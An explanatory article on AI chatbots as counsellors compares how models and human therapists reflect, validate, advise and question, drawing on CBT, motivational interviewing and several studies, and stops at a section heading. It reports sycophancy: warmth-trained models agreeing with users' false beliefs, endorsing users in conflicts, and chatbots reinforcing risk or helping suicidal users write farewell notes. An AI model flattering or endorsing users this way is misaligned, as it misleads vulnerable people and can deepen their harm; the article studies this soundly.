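# Validation and guidance in AI counselling: why reflecting a client's feelings is not enough, and what carrying out a therapeutic plan adds

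## What do reflecting, validating and guiding mean in counselling?

Counselling is a conversation in which one person, usually with training, helps another to understand a difficulty and do something about it. A counsellor can respond in a fairly small number of ways: restating what the client said, telling the client that a feeling makes sense, offering comfort, giving advice, or asking a question that starts the client examining their own thinking. Schools of therapy disagree about how much of each a client needs, and did so decades before chatbots.

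Many people now take their troubles to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to low cost, immediate availability and privacy. Some researchers complain that these models name and accept a client's feelings well but then fail to guide the client. To test that complaint, we first need to define some terms, because people use "validation" to mean several things.

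### One worry, several replies

*PSY-STEP* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) includes two replies to a client who fears that a friend now thinks badly of her. They come from separate test conversations in which a language model played the client. In one, the client keeps worrying that her friend "must think I'm a bad friend now". The counsellor, GPT-4o (a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024), replies that she sounds really worried about how her friend might see her, that this is causing her a lot of distress, and that her concern shows how much she values the friendship.

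This is an empathic reflection, in which the counsellor restates what the client said or felt, to show understanding and let her hear it. (The remark about valuing the friendship goes a little further than she did.) The client decides what happens next. She can agree, correct the wording, say more about the friend, or say "yes" and wait. The counsellor doesn't direct her attention to the idea that she is a bad friend or ask whether it is true.

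Validation means telling a client that a feeling makes sense, as in "Of course you're anxious, this friendship matters to you". *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) uses the psychologist Marsha Linehan's definition, in which validation communicates that a person's responses "make sense and are understandable". The validation in the paper's experiment was minimal. Students listened to a recording in which, for example, their mother rejected them over low exam marks. They then saw an on-screen message that named the emotion they had rated highest and added that 90% of others had reported similarly, with no comment on whether the mother was right.

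A counsellor can accept a feeling without endorsing the belief behind it. "It makes sense that you're anxious" accepts a feeling, while "You're right, she probably does think that" endorses a belief, which a counsellor who has never met the friend has no grounds to do. In *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), the US government's guide for addiction counsellors, SAMHSA likewise says that a counsellor can be supportive without agreeing with what the client says. Staff in *Exploring staff perceptions of the utility of clinician connections* described learning to validate the emotions of people whose behaviour was harmful or destructive without condoning the behaviour. This is harder in conversation, because a client may well take a warm reply that never addresses the belief as agreement with it.

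Reassurance means telling a client that things are, or will be, all right. Here it might be "I'm sure she doesn't think that." Lee and colleagues quote a real example from another conversation, in which SmileChat, a model built for empathetic dialogue, tells a frustrated client that accepting imperfections may take time and effort, "but I believe you can do it". Reassurance gives the client nothing to work out. She can only believe it or not, and if the worry returns, she may need somebody to reassure her again.

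Advice such as "Text her tonight and ask if she's upset" at least gives the client a task, and the friend's answer might settle the matter. But the idea is the counsellor's, and a client who is too frightened to send the text has one more thing to feel bad about.

In the second printed conversation, the client says that she should have done something to prevent her friend's headache. The counsellor, a model called STEPPER that Lee and colleagues trained to follow a therapy plan, remarks that she sounds concerned about her role, then asks what she thinks it means to be a "bad friend". If she answers "someone who doesn't care", she may notice that her worrying is evidence that she does care. She might just as easily list her faults, and then the counsellor would have more work to do.

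STEPPER's reply also begins with a reflection, but unlike the other model's reply, it then goes further. Lee and colleagues picked these examples to show their model's strengths, so although they illustrate the two kinds of reply well, they don't show how often either model produces them.

### Rogers and the reflective tradition

The reflective tradition in counselling comes from the American psychologist Carl Rogers, who founded client-centred (later "person-centred") therapy. *Client-Centered Therapy* (Rogers, 1986) states the central hypothesis that people have within themselves "vast resources" for understanding themselves and for changing their attitudes and behaviour, and that they can draw on these resources in the right psychological climate. The therapist creates this climate by being genuine and warm, accepting the client unconditionally, and accurately understanding what the client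 feels. On this view, a counsellor who mostly listens and reflects is already providing the real help, so critics who call such a counsellor passive need to explain what is wrong with the hypothesis.

In an essay on empathy, Rogers recalled his surprise that simply listening very attentively was useful. A social worker then taught him to listen for the emotions behind the client's words. In a passage that the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy reproduces, he wrote that he had become "very unhappy" with the term "reflection of feelings" because too many courses taught it as a wooden technique. Some had students pick the "correct" reflection from a multiple-choice list.

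A good reflection involves guesswork. SAMHSA distinguishes simple reflections, which repeat or rephrase what the client said, from complex ones, which put the underlying meaning or feeling into different words. If a client says, "I drink because I am lonely," the counsellor thinks through what "lonely" could mean (a dead spouse, trouble making friends, nothing to say to the family), considers the rest of the conversation, and offers a best guess: "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends." The client then confirms or corrects it. So the counsellor guides the client a little even when reflecting, by choosing which meaning to offer.

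In *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, an address to a congress of therapists, Padesky (2019) recommended that they stop paraphrasing and become a "humble parrot". If a client says "I had a tough week" and the therapist answers that it sounds challenging, the client has to stop and check whether "challenging" is the right word, and may wonder what the therapist meant by it. Padesky argues from clinical experience, but the argument suggests that a fluent rewording, which language models produce easily, is not necessarily the better reflection.

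### The thought between the event and the feeling

Padesky works in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy for identifying and testing unhelpful thoughts and changing the behaviour tied to them. The medical reference StatPearls (2026) traces CBT to the 1960s, when Aaron Beck noticed that his depressed patients often expressed thoughts that were not valid. The Beck Institute's *About Cognitive Behavior Therapy* summarises Beck's model as the idea that people's reactions depend more closely on how they perceive a situation than on the situation itself.

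In the CBT model, a person interprets an event at once and without meaning to, and this interpretation, called an automatic thought, produces an emotion and then some behaviour. StatPearls gives the example of a friend who passes you in a hallway without saying hello. If your automatic thought is "he hates me", you feel upset and avoid him next time. If it is "he is in a hurry", you hardly care.

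For the worried client, the event is the friend's headache, the automatic thought is that the friend must think her a bad friend, and the emotion is worry. She may be making two of the common thinking errors listed in StatPearls, mind reading (assuming what other people think) and personalization (taking complete responsibility for a bad outcome). A reflection that names her worry addresses the emotion, while the question about what "bad friend" means addresses the automatic thought, where CBT expects change to start.

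CBT therapists use this kind of questioning to lead clients to examine their own thoughts, and call it guided discovery. Many people also call it "Socratic questioning", but Neenan and Dryden, in *Guided discovery*, treat Socratic questioning as one method of guided discovery. They add that a therapist should stop using questions when the client would clearly gain more from a direct explanation.

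Padesky recalled that in 1993 many cognitive therapists were teaching Socratic questioning as a way to change clients' minds. Her objection was that its purpose should be to guide discovery. A therapist who sets out to change a mind already has the answer, and the questions are a slow way of delivering it. Padesky's alternative has four stages, and a client who says "I looked so weird at the party" can show how they go:

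1. Informational questions. Who was there? How do you know you looked weird?
2. Empathic listening, including for what is missing. If the client never mentions anyone else's reaction, the therapist can ask what other people said.
3. A summary, preferably on paper and in the client's own words.
4. Analytical or synthesizing questions. What do you make of this? How does it fit with your original belief?

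By 2019 Padesky had added questions about what comes next, such as how the client could use these ideas during the week. Listening is the second stage, so by this account a therapist who skips it and asks clever questions instead is not doing guided discovery. The question about the "bad friend" belongs only to the first stage, and most of the work would come after it.

A counsellor organises that work over a whole session with a therapeutic plan, which is the aim and strategy they choose for a stage of counselling. An action sequence is the ordered list of concrete actions that puts the plan into practice. Guided therapeutic execution means carrying out the plan through those actions and moving on from each step once it has achieved its purpose.

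### Acceptance and change in one conversation

Several traditions combine Rogers's acceptance with a push towards change. Motivational interviewing (MI) stays closest to Rogers. *What is motivational interviewing?*, from the London health trust Tavistock and Portman, reports that the psychologist William Miller saw that convincing, warning or shaming people about their drinking often had the opposite effect. While he was on sabbatical in Norway, students questioned him about his own method, and he realised that he was listening selectively, which moved the conversation towards change and left the client to make the arguments for it. He named the approach in 1983.

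In SAMHSA's description of motivational interviewing (MI), most clients are ambivalent, so they voice both "change talk" (reasons to change) and "sustain talk" (reasons not to). The counsellor reflects the change talk so that the client hears it and builds on it, and follows each open question with two or more reflections. Miller and Rollnick's *Motivational Interviewing* divides the work into engaging, focusing, evoking and planning, with planning centred on the question "How will you get there?" MI is more directive than purely person-centred counselling, but it guides largely through reflections, so its guidance is hard to measure by counting questions.

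In a recorded talk, *Merging Acceptance and Change in Therapy*, Linehan describes starting out as a behaviour therapist who told patients what the problem was and proposed to work on it. Patients heard this as an accusation ("You're saying I'm the problem?"). Linehan then tried being kind and accepting and listening, but patients asked whether they were going to get any help. This led to dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), which combines acceptance with change and teaches every patient practical skills.

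Linehan first developed DBT for chronically suicidal patients. *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* reports that problem solving alone felt invalidating to these patients and led to anger and dropout, while acceptance alone left their problems unchanged. This is a clinician's account of trial and error with a severely distressed group, so someone worried about a friend's headache may need a different mix of acceptance and problem solving.

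The three-stage model in psychologist Clara Hill's *Helping skills* (2020) is a convenient way to see how reflecting, validating and guiding fit together. In the exploration stage, the helper guides clients through their thoughts and feelings. In the insight stage, clients work out the causes and consequences of harmful thoughts and behaviours. In the action stage, they make changes. *Formality in psychotherapy*, a study of trainee therapists in Hong Kong, describes the model's skills as client-centred, psychodynamic and cognitive-behavioural in origin.

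Reflection and support belong mainly to the exploration stage, and hurrying past it can mean looking for solutions before anyone understands the problem. In *PsyProbe*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a counselling system for this stage alone. It asks few questions about strengths and coping, because they can turn the conversation towards solutions too early. The order of the stages is not rigid. In the newest edition of their textbook *Helping Skills*, Hill, Chui and Gerstenblith (2025) recast the three stages as goals to make the model more fluid.

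If reflection and guidance are phases of one process, a single reply is weak evidence of how good a counsellor is. GPT-4o's reflection to the worried client would be good as a third turn, but concerning if the previous twenty-nine turns had all been like it.

### How a chat model gets its manner

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text. They, or anyone building a counselling system on it, can then shape its replies in three main ways.

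- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. Lee and colleagues used one to make GPT-4o act as a skilled CBT counsellor. It changes nothing inside the model.
- Fine-tuning is further training on example conversations. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its replies come to resemble the examples.
- Preference training uses pairs of replies in which a person, or another model, has marked one as better. The training makes replies like the better one more likely.

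## Do chat models validate clients instead of guiding them?

Several teams have labelled what the counsellor does in each reply and compared how often models and people do each thing. Models validate a great deal, but the chatbots of 2024 also gave more advice than human therapists did, and when researchers had 2026 models continue real therapy sessions, the models mostly asked questions. The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that models validate clients instead of guiding them. A model's behaviour also depends heavily on its instructions and on whether a human started the session.

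### More comfort and more advice

Scholich and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave the same two stories to 17 licensed therapists and to chatbots popular in May 2024, including ChatGPT, Replika and Pi. In one, the client is caught between a girlfriend and a disapproving family. In the other, the client describes depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. Each story was five or six fixed messages, and the therapists typed a reply to each message as they would to a real person. Two raters labelled every reply using a standard list of therapist interventions.

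The first two columns of figures below are the averages Scholich and colleagues report. Their chatbots wrote about 1,415 words, compared with the therapists' 393, so the last two columns show each average divided by the word count.

| What the replier did | Therapists | Chatbots | Therapists, per 1,000 words | Chatbots, per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmed something the client did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
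| Reassured the client | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| Taught or explained something | 2.4 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Asked the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 2.4 |
| Named an emotion | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

In the raw counts, the chatbots comforted and advised more than the therapists did, and asked about half as many questions. They named the client's emotions exactly as often as the therapists, which fits poorly with the idea that chatbots are especially good at naming feelings.

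Per word, however, the therapists made more suggestions than the chatbots and affirmed slightly more. It's not obvious which comparison is fairer. A client who gets seven suggestions has to deal with all seven, however much text surrounds them. But the raters labelled whole messages, and a longer message gave them more to label. By either measure, the chatbots asked fewer questions and gave more reassurance than the therapists, although the 17 therapists averaged only 0.2 reassurances each, or three or four in total.

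The researchers had fixed the client's next message in advance, so nobody got answers to their questions. The therapists asked anyway, which suggests that asking is a habit for them. But the design can't show whether their questions would have helped.

The therapists also read some of the chatbots' conversations and commented aloud. They liked the opening reflections, and one thought ChatGPT's was very similar to what a therapist would say. But they objected that the chatbots validated the client and then moved quickly to suggestions or explanations without finding out more. One therapist, reading Pi's reply about the girlfriend, pointed out that nobody knew whether the client had met her last week or three years ago. Another said that Replika's advice sounded like an intern who wants to help and so tells clients what to do.

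In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mix in models that are now several generations old (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2). They told each model to act as a therapist. In some runs, the model wrote the next reply in real transcripts, most of them from motivational interviewing. In others, it held a full conversation with GPT-4 playing the client. A GPT-based classifier then labelled each reply for 13 behaviours.

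GPT-4 reflected on the client's needs in 40.0% of its replies, against 23.4% for the average human therapist, and on the client's strengths in 39.1%, against 9.5%. It offered problem-solving in 57.8%, against 25.9%, and planning in 57.1%, against 17.1%. If advice counts as guidance, GPT-4 guided clients more than twice as often as the therapists did. But it asked less often about clients' experiences (29.8% of replies, against 44.0%) and emotions (2.2%, against 11.7%).

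These numbers are rough. The classifier made many mistakes, with an F1 score (which combines missed and false labels) of 57.7% out of 100%. The "normalizing" category also combines validation, empathy and reassurance. GPT-4 did this in 45.5% of replies and the therapists in 20.5%, but we can't tell from this whether GPT-4 was telling clients that their feelings made sense or that everything would be fine. The models also differed from each other, and the larger Llama 2 asked about experiences slightly more often than the therapists did.

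In a side experiment, Chiu and colleagues added single instructions to the prompt. When they told GPT-4 to focus more on questions that let clients express their experiences, the share of replies with such questions rose from 29.9% to 57.0%, well above the human average. Telling it to focus less on solutions cut problem-solving from 47.6% to 26.5%. The three weaker models followed these instructions less reliably. This is the most useful result for interpreting later studies, because it shows that how often a model asks questions or offers solutions depends partly on its instructions.

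### A whole session in one reply

These replies contain so much comfort and advice partly because a model tends to fit both into every message. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled phrases by their function in replies to people seeking support on Reddit. Their first study covered 303 replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and 290 from people with a background in psychology.

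All three models paraphrased the post in at least 97% of their replies, validated in at least 90%, and gave advice in at least 89%. The people gave advice about as often (88.6%). The models rarely asked questions (1% to 11% of replies, depending on the model).

Around 90% of the models' replies, compared with 61% of the people's, first paraphrased and validated what the client had said, sometimes added sympathy or encouragement, and then gave advice or information. In terms of Hill's three stages, the model goes from exploration to action within a couple of hundred words, without hearing from the client in between. A counsellor who did the same things over half an hour would have had many chances to learn that the advice was wrong.

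Three slightly newer models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) still validated in 89% to 96% of replies, but advice fell to about 55% for two of them and 81% for the third. This looks like a shift towards validating without advising, which is the behaviour people complain about. The drop might also come from a change in method, because Gueorguieva and colleagues used human annotators for the earlier models' replies and a language model for the newer ones.

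For a more current model, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected 8,930 replies from GPT-5.6 Luna to nearly 3,000 Reddit posts in which people were venting or asking for advice. Two other language models checked each reply for nine behaviours, which fell into three groups:

- Soothing, which covers validating the emotion, calming the person down and affirming their worth. Each of these appeared in 80% to 93% of replies.
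- Reframing, which covers offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction and gently questioning the person's moral judgement. Each appeared in 68% to 85%.
- Endorsing, which covers agreeing with the person's account of what caused the problem, agreeing with their judgement of other people, and intensifying the emotion. Each appeared in 19% to 40%.

GPT-5.6 usually comforts people and also offers them a different way to see the situation, which appears to contradict the complaint that chat models validate instead of guiding. But a reframe in a first reply is the model's own idea, offered before the person has answered any questions. In Padesky's version of guided discovery, the client produces the new interpretation, and it comes last. Somebody who wanted CBT could reasonably object that GPT-5.6 supplies the interpretation instead of helping them reach it.

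The endorsement figures are harder to judge because Chi and colleagues had no human replies to compare them with, and agreeing with someone is sometimes right, for instance when another person has clearly treated them unfairly. But the figures do show another effect of instructions. Compared with having no role, the model reframed more and endorsed less when the prompt described it as a licensed therapist, and reframed less and endorsed more when the prompt described it as a close friend. Both roles made it more soothing, by between a third and a half of a standard deviation. The shifts in reframing and endorsing were smaller, around a fifth of a standard deviation or less, but each came from a two-sentence prompt.

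All of these are first replies, but *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an audit of nine models in which concerning behaviour often built up over a conversation. Validation and reassurance that seemed supportive reinforced whatever was making the simulated user vulnerable. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same family, except for the Grok models.

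*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (Axios, 2026) reports a similar trend in a larger set of tests. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to reinforce delusions, but most still helped too readily with things like farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Both projects looked at severe risk, so they don't establish how often current models validate someone with an ordinary worry, but they are a good reason not to assume that the 2024 counts still hold.

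### What 2026 models do in longer sessions

Baldo and colleagues looked at longer sessions, using three models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2). In the first of two tests, they gave a model a real therapy transcript up to some point and had it write the clinician's next turn, so they could compare it with what the clinician actually did. In the second, the model led a session from the start with a simulated client. They wrote 40 client profiles based on the topics in the real transcripts.

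A separate language model labelled each turn with one or more of ten therapeutic "moves". Its labels matched those of five psychologists about as closely as the psychologists' labels matched one another. The table shows the percentage of turns containing each of the main moves, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Human clinicians | Models continuing a human session | Models leading a simulated session |
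|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for information | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Reflecting or validating | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpreting | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Planning an action | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Teaching or rehearsing a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Explaining how something works | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Challenging a belief | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

When the models took over a human session (middle column), they reflected or validated about a third as often as the clinicians and asked questions more than twice as often, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint.

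Baldo and colleagues give an example in which a client says that their marriage has ended and that they have been very low and anxious since. The clinician proposes starting with the depression and asks whether that sounds all right. Of 16 replies that the models generated at the same point, 14 only asked for information, such as how long ago the divorce happened. Such questions are reasonable, but they leave the client without any idea of what the session is for.

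When the models led the session themselves, they asked fewer questions and reflected much more, though still less than the clinicians did. GPT 5.6 Terra changed most, nearly halving its questions and roughly tripling its reflections. These rates depend so heavily on what is already in the conversation that it is difficult to say what any model's "natural" rate is.

#### Continuing an exercise without ever starting one

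The clearest difference is in teaching skills, which clinicians did in 8.3% of turns and models did in 0.3% when they led the session. Models continuing a clinician's session taught skills in 7.6% of turns, about as often as the clinicians did.

Baldo and colleagues explain this by noting that practising a skill usually takes several turns in a row. Once a clinician has set up a role-play, the next step is obvious from the transcript, and the model supplies it. Without a clinician, the model almost never sets up a role-play itself.

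In their second example, this happens when a client who has been putting off a decision about pay rates agrees to work on it. The clinician starts an exercise, asking the client to picture the deadline arriving and the new rates already announced. Of 18 model replies, 16 only asked for information, such as the worst that people might think. A CBT therapist might well ask that, since it could bring out the automatic thought. But the client would then be describing the feared situation, whereas the clinician had the client start rehearsing it.

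A labelling rule makes the contrast look sharper than it otherwise might. Each line a clinician speaks in a role-play counts separately as skill building, so one long role-play can produce many skill-building turns, both for the clinician and for any model that simply stays in character. But the sessions the models led had almost no exercises, and that finding doesn't depend on this rule.

The models did try to get clients to do things. In one session led by GLM 5.2, the model raised practical steps five times between 53% and 69% of the way through. It suggested ten minutes of sketching and asked when the client could fit it in, then suggested calling the doctor and asked which day would suit. Baldo and colleagues contrast this with human sessions in which the clinician planned something, went back to exploring for more than 50 turns, and returned to planning near the end. They chose these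 examples to illustrate a pattern, so no single one is strong evidence. But the examples fit the averages, in which models leading a session planned actions somewhat more often than the clinicians and taught almost nothing, so clients left with tasks they hadn't practised.

#### How much of this comes from the prompt?

Some of the models' tendency to validate instead of guide probably comes from their instructions. Baldo and colleagues told the models to limit each turn to two sentences and to one thing, which could be a question, a reflection or a proposed focus. A single question "with no preamble" counted as a valid turn. They also told the models to explore each topic in depth, ask about specifics, avoid wrapping up and let the client decide when to end.

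A model with the older habit of doing everything at once might write "That sounds exhausting. What happened after he left?", which counts as both a reflection and a question. Under these rules, the model has to drop one of them, and the prompt specifically approves of a question on its own. The rule should therefore reduce reflection at least as much as it increases questioning. The instruction to dig into specifics then makes questions the obvious choice in the turns that follow. A large effect is plausible, since one sentence nearly doubled GPT-4's questions about experiences in the experiment by Chiu and colleagues.

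The prompt could also be suppressing exercises. Its list of permitted turns doesn't include teaching a skill, and a breathing exercise is hard to introduce in two sentences. When Baldo and colleagues made the model choose from a set of tools that included skill building, the rate in model-led sessions rose only to 1.9%. This suggests that the missing entry wasn't the only cause, although the two-sentence limit still applied.

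The prompt can't fully explain the questions either, because the models had the same instructions in both tests but asked for information in 64.4% of turns in one and 46.0% in the other. Baldo and colleagues didn't run a version without the one-thing rule, which would be the simplest way to find out how much it matters.

The human side of the comparison has problems too. The clinicians were speaking rather than typing as the models were, and people often say "okay" while they listen. The labelling rules count a lone "okay" as reflecting or validating, so the clinicians' 56.6% may include many turns with no real reflection. The transcripts also came from a collection that includes training demonstrations, and the team dropped any that didn't illustrate the therapy well. The remaining sessions might contain more exercises than ordinary appointments do.

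The simulated clients were also unusual because their instructions required at least 40 messages covering at least four topics, and told them to raise doubts about any suggestion for several messages before accepting it. A real client could say "fine, I'll try that" and leave. When the client isn't allowed to end the conversation early, the model has to keep replying, and asking questions is an easy way to do that.

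### Is this one problem with timing?

The studies found three different problems. The chatbots that Scholich and colleagues tested reassured too much by the therapists' standards. Those chatbots also gave advice before they had enough information, as did GPT-4. The 2026 models that Baldo and colleagues tested kept asking questions when a clinician would have moved on.

All three may be failures of timing. Comfort, advice and questions are each useful at some point in a session, and perhaps the models can produce all of them but switch between them at the wrong moments. This is an inference from comparing the studies, none of which set out to test it.

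Several results fit this idea. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study objected less to the chatbots' advice than to its coming straight after the validation, with no inquiry in between. The template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found has a sensible order but leaves no gap for the client to respond. The finding about exercises is almost exactly what the idea predicts, since the models could carry out a step that they didn't begin on their own.

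The 17 therapists hardly ever reassured anyone in either story, so the simpler description is that the chatbots gave too much reassurance, rather than giving it at the wrong moment.

Chiu and colleagues' results are also less helpful to the idea than they first appear. They report that GPT-4 started planning 2.6 turns earlier than the average therapist and normalizing 1.0 turn later, which sounds like poor sequencing. But they also tallied all 13 behaviours by whether GPT-4 looked more like the therapists in good sessions or in poor ones. On timing, it was closer to the good sessions for 46% of behaviours and to the poor ones for 8%. On frequency, it was closer to the good sessions for 31% and to the poor ones for 46%. By that tally, GPT-4's trouble was mostly with how much it did, and its timing was fairly good. (The tally is hard to square with the paper's own text, which describes four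 of GPT-4's timings as resembling poor sessions, so it may not deserve much trust.)

A simpler explanation is that each model may have done what its setup encouraged. General-purpose assistants are built to solve problems, so they gave advice. Models instructed to explore deeply in short turns asked question after question. This explains both behaviours without assuming a deeper problem with timing, and it is consistent with the evidence that a sentence or two of instruction can change these rates. It explains the lack of exercises less well, since they stayed rare even after the team added skill building as an option.

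So the sequencing idea seems most plausible for exercises, doubtful for reassurance and unresolved for questions. A better test would change only the instructions, with the same model and client, and check whether the counsellor moves on once the client has said enough. Raters would need to see a fairly long stretch of the conversation to judge that. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), three coders with counselling training scored single replies for goal persistence (how well the counsellor holds on to the aim of the session), and their average agreement was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

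## Why would training for warmth make a model reassure and agree?

The chatbots of 2024 reassured clients more than therapists did. A popular explanation is that developers train models to be pleasant, which also makes them more likely to reassure and agree. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tends to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests.

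One experiment shows fairly convincingly that fine-tuning a model to sound warmer can make it agree with false statements. The case that ordinary preference training has a similar effect is weaker than it first looks. Neither kind of training explains very well why some models give too much advice or ask too many questions.

### Fine-tuning models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models (two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen) on warmer versions of real ChatGPT replies. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to be warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. Only about a sixth of the conversations were requests for advice. The rest were a mix of factual, creative, technical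 and other exchanges.

The original and warm versions of each model then answered questions with known answers. Warm models made more errors on all four tests:

- Medical questions: up 8.6 percentage points
- Common misconceptions: up 8.4 points
- Conspiracy theories and other disinformation: up 5.4 points
- Trivia: up 4.9 points

The average rise was 7.4 points, and the original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages.)

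To test for sycophancy, the team added a wrong belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the warm and original models made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

Sadness had an effect even when the user stated no belief. When the message included a sad remark, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and agreement. This is worrying for counselling, where many clients are sad and some of their beliefs about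 themselves are false.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and maths, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.

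As a check, the team also fine-tuned "cold" versions of three of the models, using the same conversations but with direct, emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so the extra training was not harmful in itself. Instructing a model in its system prompt to be warm also tended to raise errors, but the increases were smaller and less consistent.

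#### What the experiment trained directly

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the study's preprint, includes the instructions that GPT-4o followed when rewriting. GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement", and acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. The team trained the models to validate and reassure, so the experiment can't show that warmth leads to either.

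Agreement with false beliefs, by contrast, looks like a side effect, since the instructions didn't include it and required GPT-4o to preserve every fact. But we don't know which part of the warm style caused it, because the instructions for the cold version removed reassurance and validation along with the friendly tone. A model that learned to be chatty and say "we" without comforting anyone might have stayed accurate.

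The other big limitation is that these tests used questions with answers that can be checked, such as the capital of France. A counsellor can't look up whether a client's friend thinks badly of her. Also, a client who says "I'm a bad friend" probably wants to hear "No, you're not", which contradicts her belief without examining it. So a model could disagree with every false belief in these tests and still reassure clients far too much. Ibrahim and colleagues do report early evidence that in personal-advice scenarios, which are closer to counselling, the warm models affirmed users when they shouldn't have.

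They suggest two reasons for the side effect but tested neither. People often soften the truth when they are being warm, so a model that learns from human writing may learn the two habits together. Or human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier preference training, and the fine-tuning may then have strengthened that tendency in the model.

### Do people prefer a model that agrees with them?

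If raters like agreement, preference training should produce more of it, and users do seem to like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a version that endorsed what they had done, and the rest to a version that didn't.

People who got the endorsing version rated its replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced they had been in the right (by about one point on a seven-point scale) and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (by about half a point). A second experiment, in which 804 people read about hypothetical conflicts, had similar results. A developer who trains on users' ratings could therefore reward the model for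 making users worse at resolving their conflicts.

Models can please people without agreeing with any particular claim. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting a person's self-image too much, either by affirming them or by not challenging them. The study compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, compared with 60% for people.

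One user asked how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. The human reply offered another explanation for the silence, suggesting that the user remember all the times they couldn't answer straight away and assume their friends were in the same position. GPT-4o called the anxiety "completely understandable" and told the user they weren't alone.

The 76% figure doesn't show that models validate too much for counselling. The study counted reassurance as "emotional validation" and compared models mostly with forum users and advice columnists. Counsellors presumably validate more than strangers on Reddit do. The clinicians in *Move by Move* reflected or validated in over half of their turns.

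Users also disagree about whether constant validation is harmful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concerns in about 9% of them, for instance that constant validation could reinforce harmful thoughts or encourage people to cut off relationships. Other users defended the same behaviour as a legitimate therapeutic technique.

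### How much agreement is in the preference data?

Experiments in which people like an agreeable chatbot don't show that raters choose agreeable replies in the datasets developers train on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three such datasets. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user, and the researchers then compared the preferred replies with the rejected ones.

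In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' replies, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Raters' preference for agreement was also often strongest when the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reasonably conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that human raters teach models to flatter.

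But when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, the largest gap in any category the paper highlights. Such claims come up in counselling, and a client complaining about a partner could easily make several in one session. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment, so how much training rewards agreement depends a lot on whose choices a developer uses.

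Community Alignment's raters also favoured the less agreeable reply, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves. These raters may have valued honesty, but if many of the claims were harsh, such as "I'm useless", the less agreeable reply may have been the more comforting one.

#### When a language model does the rating

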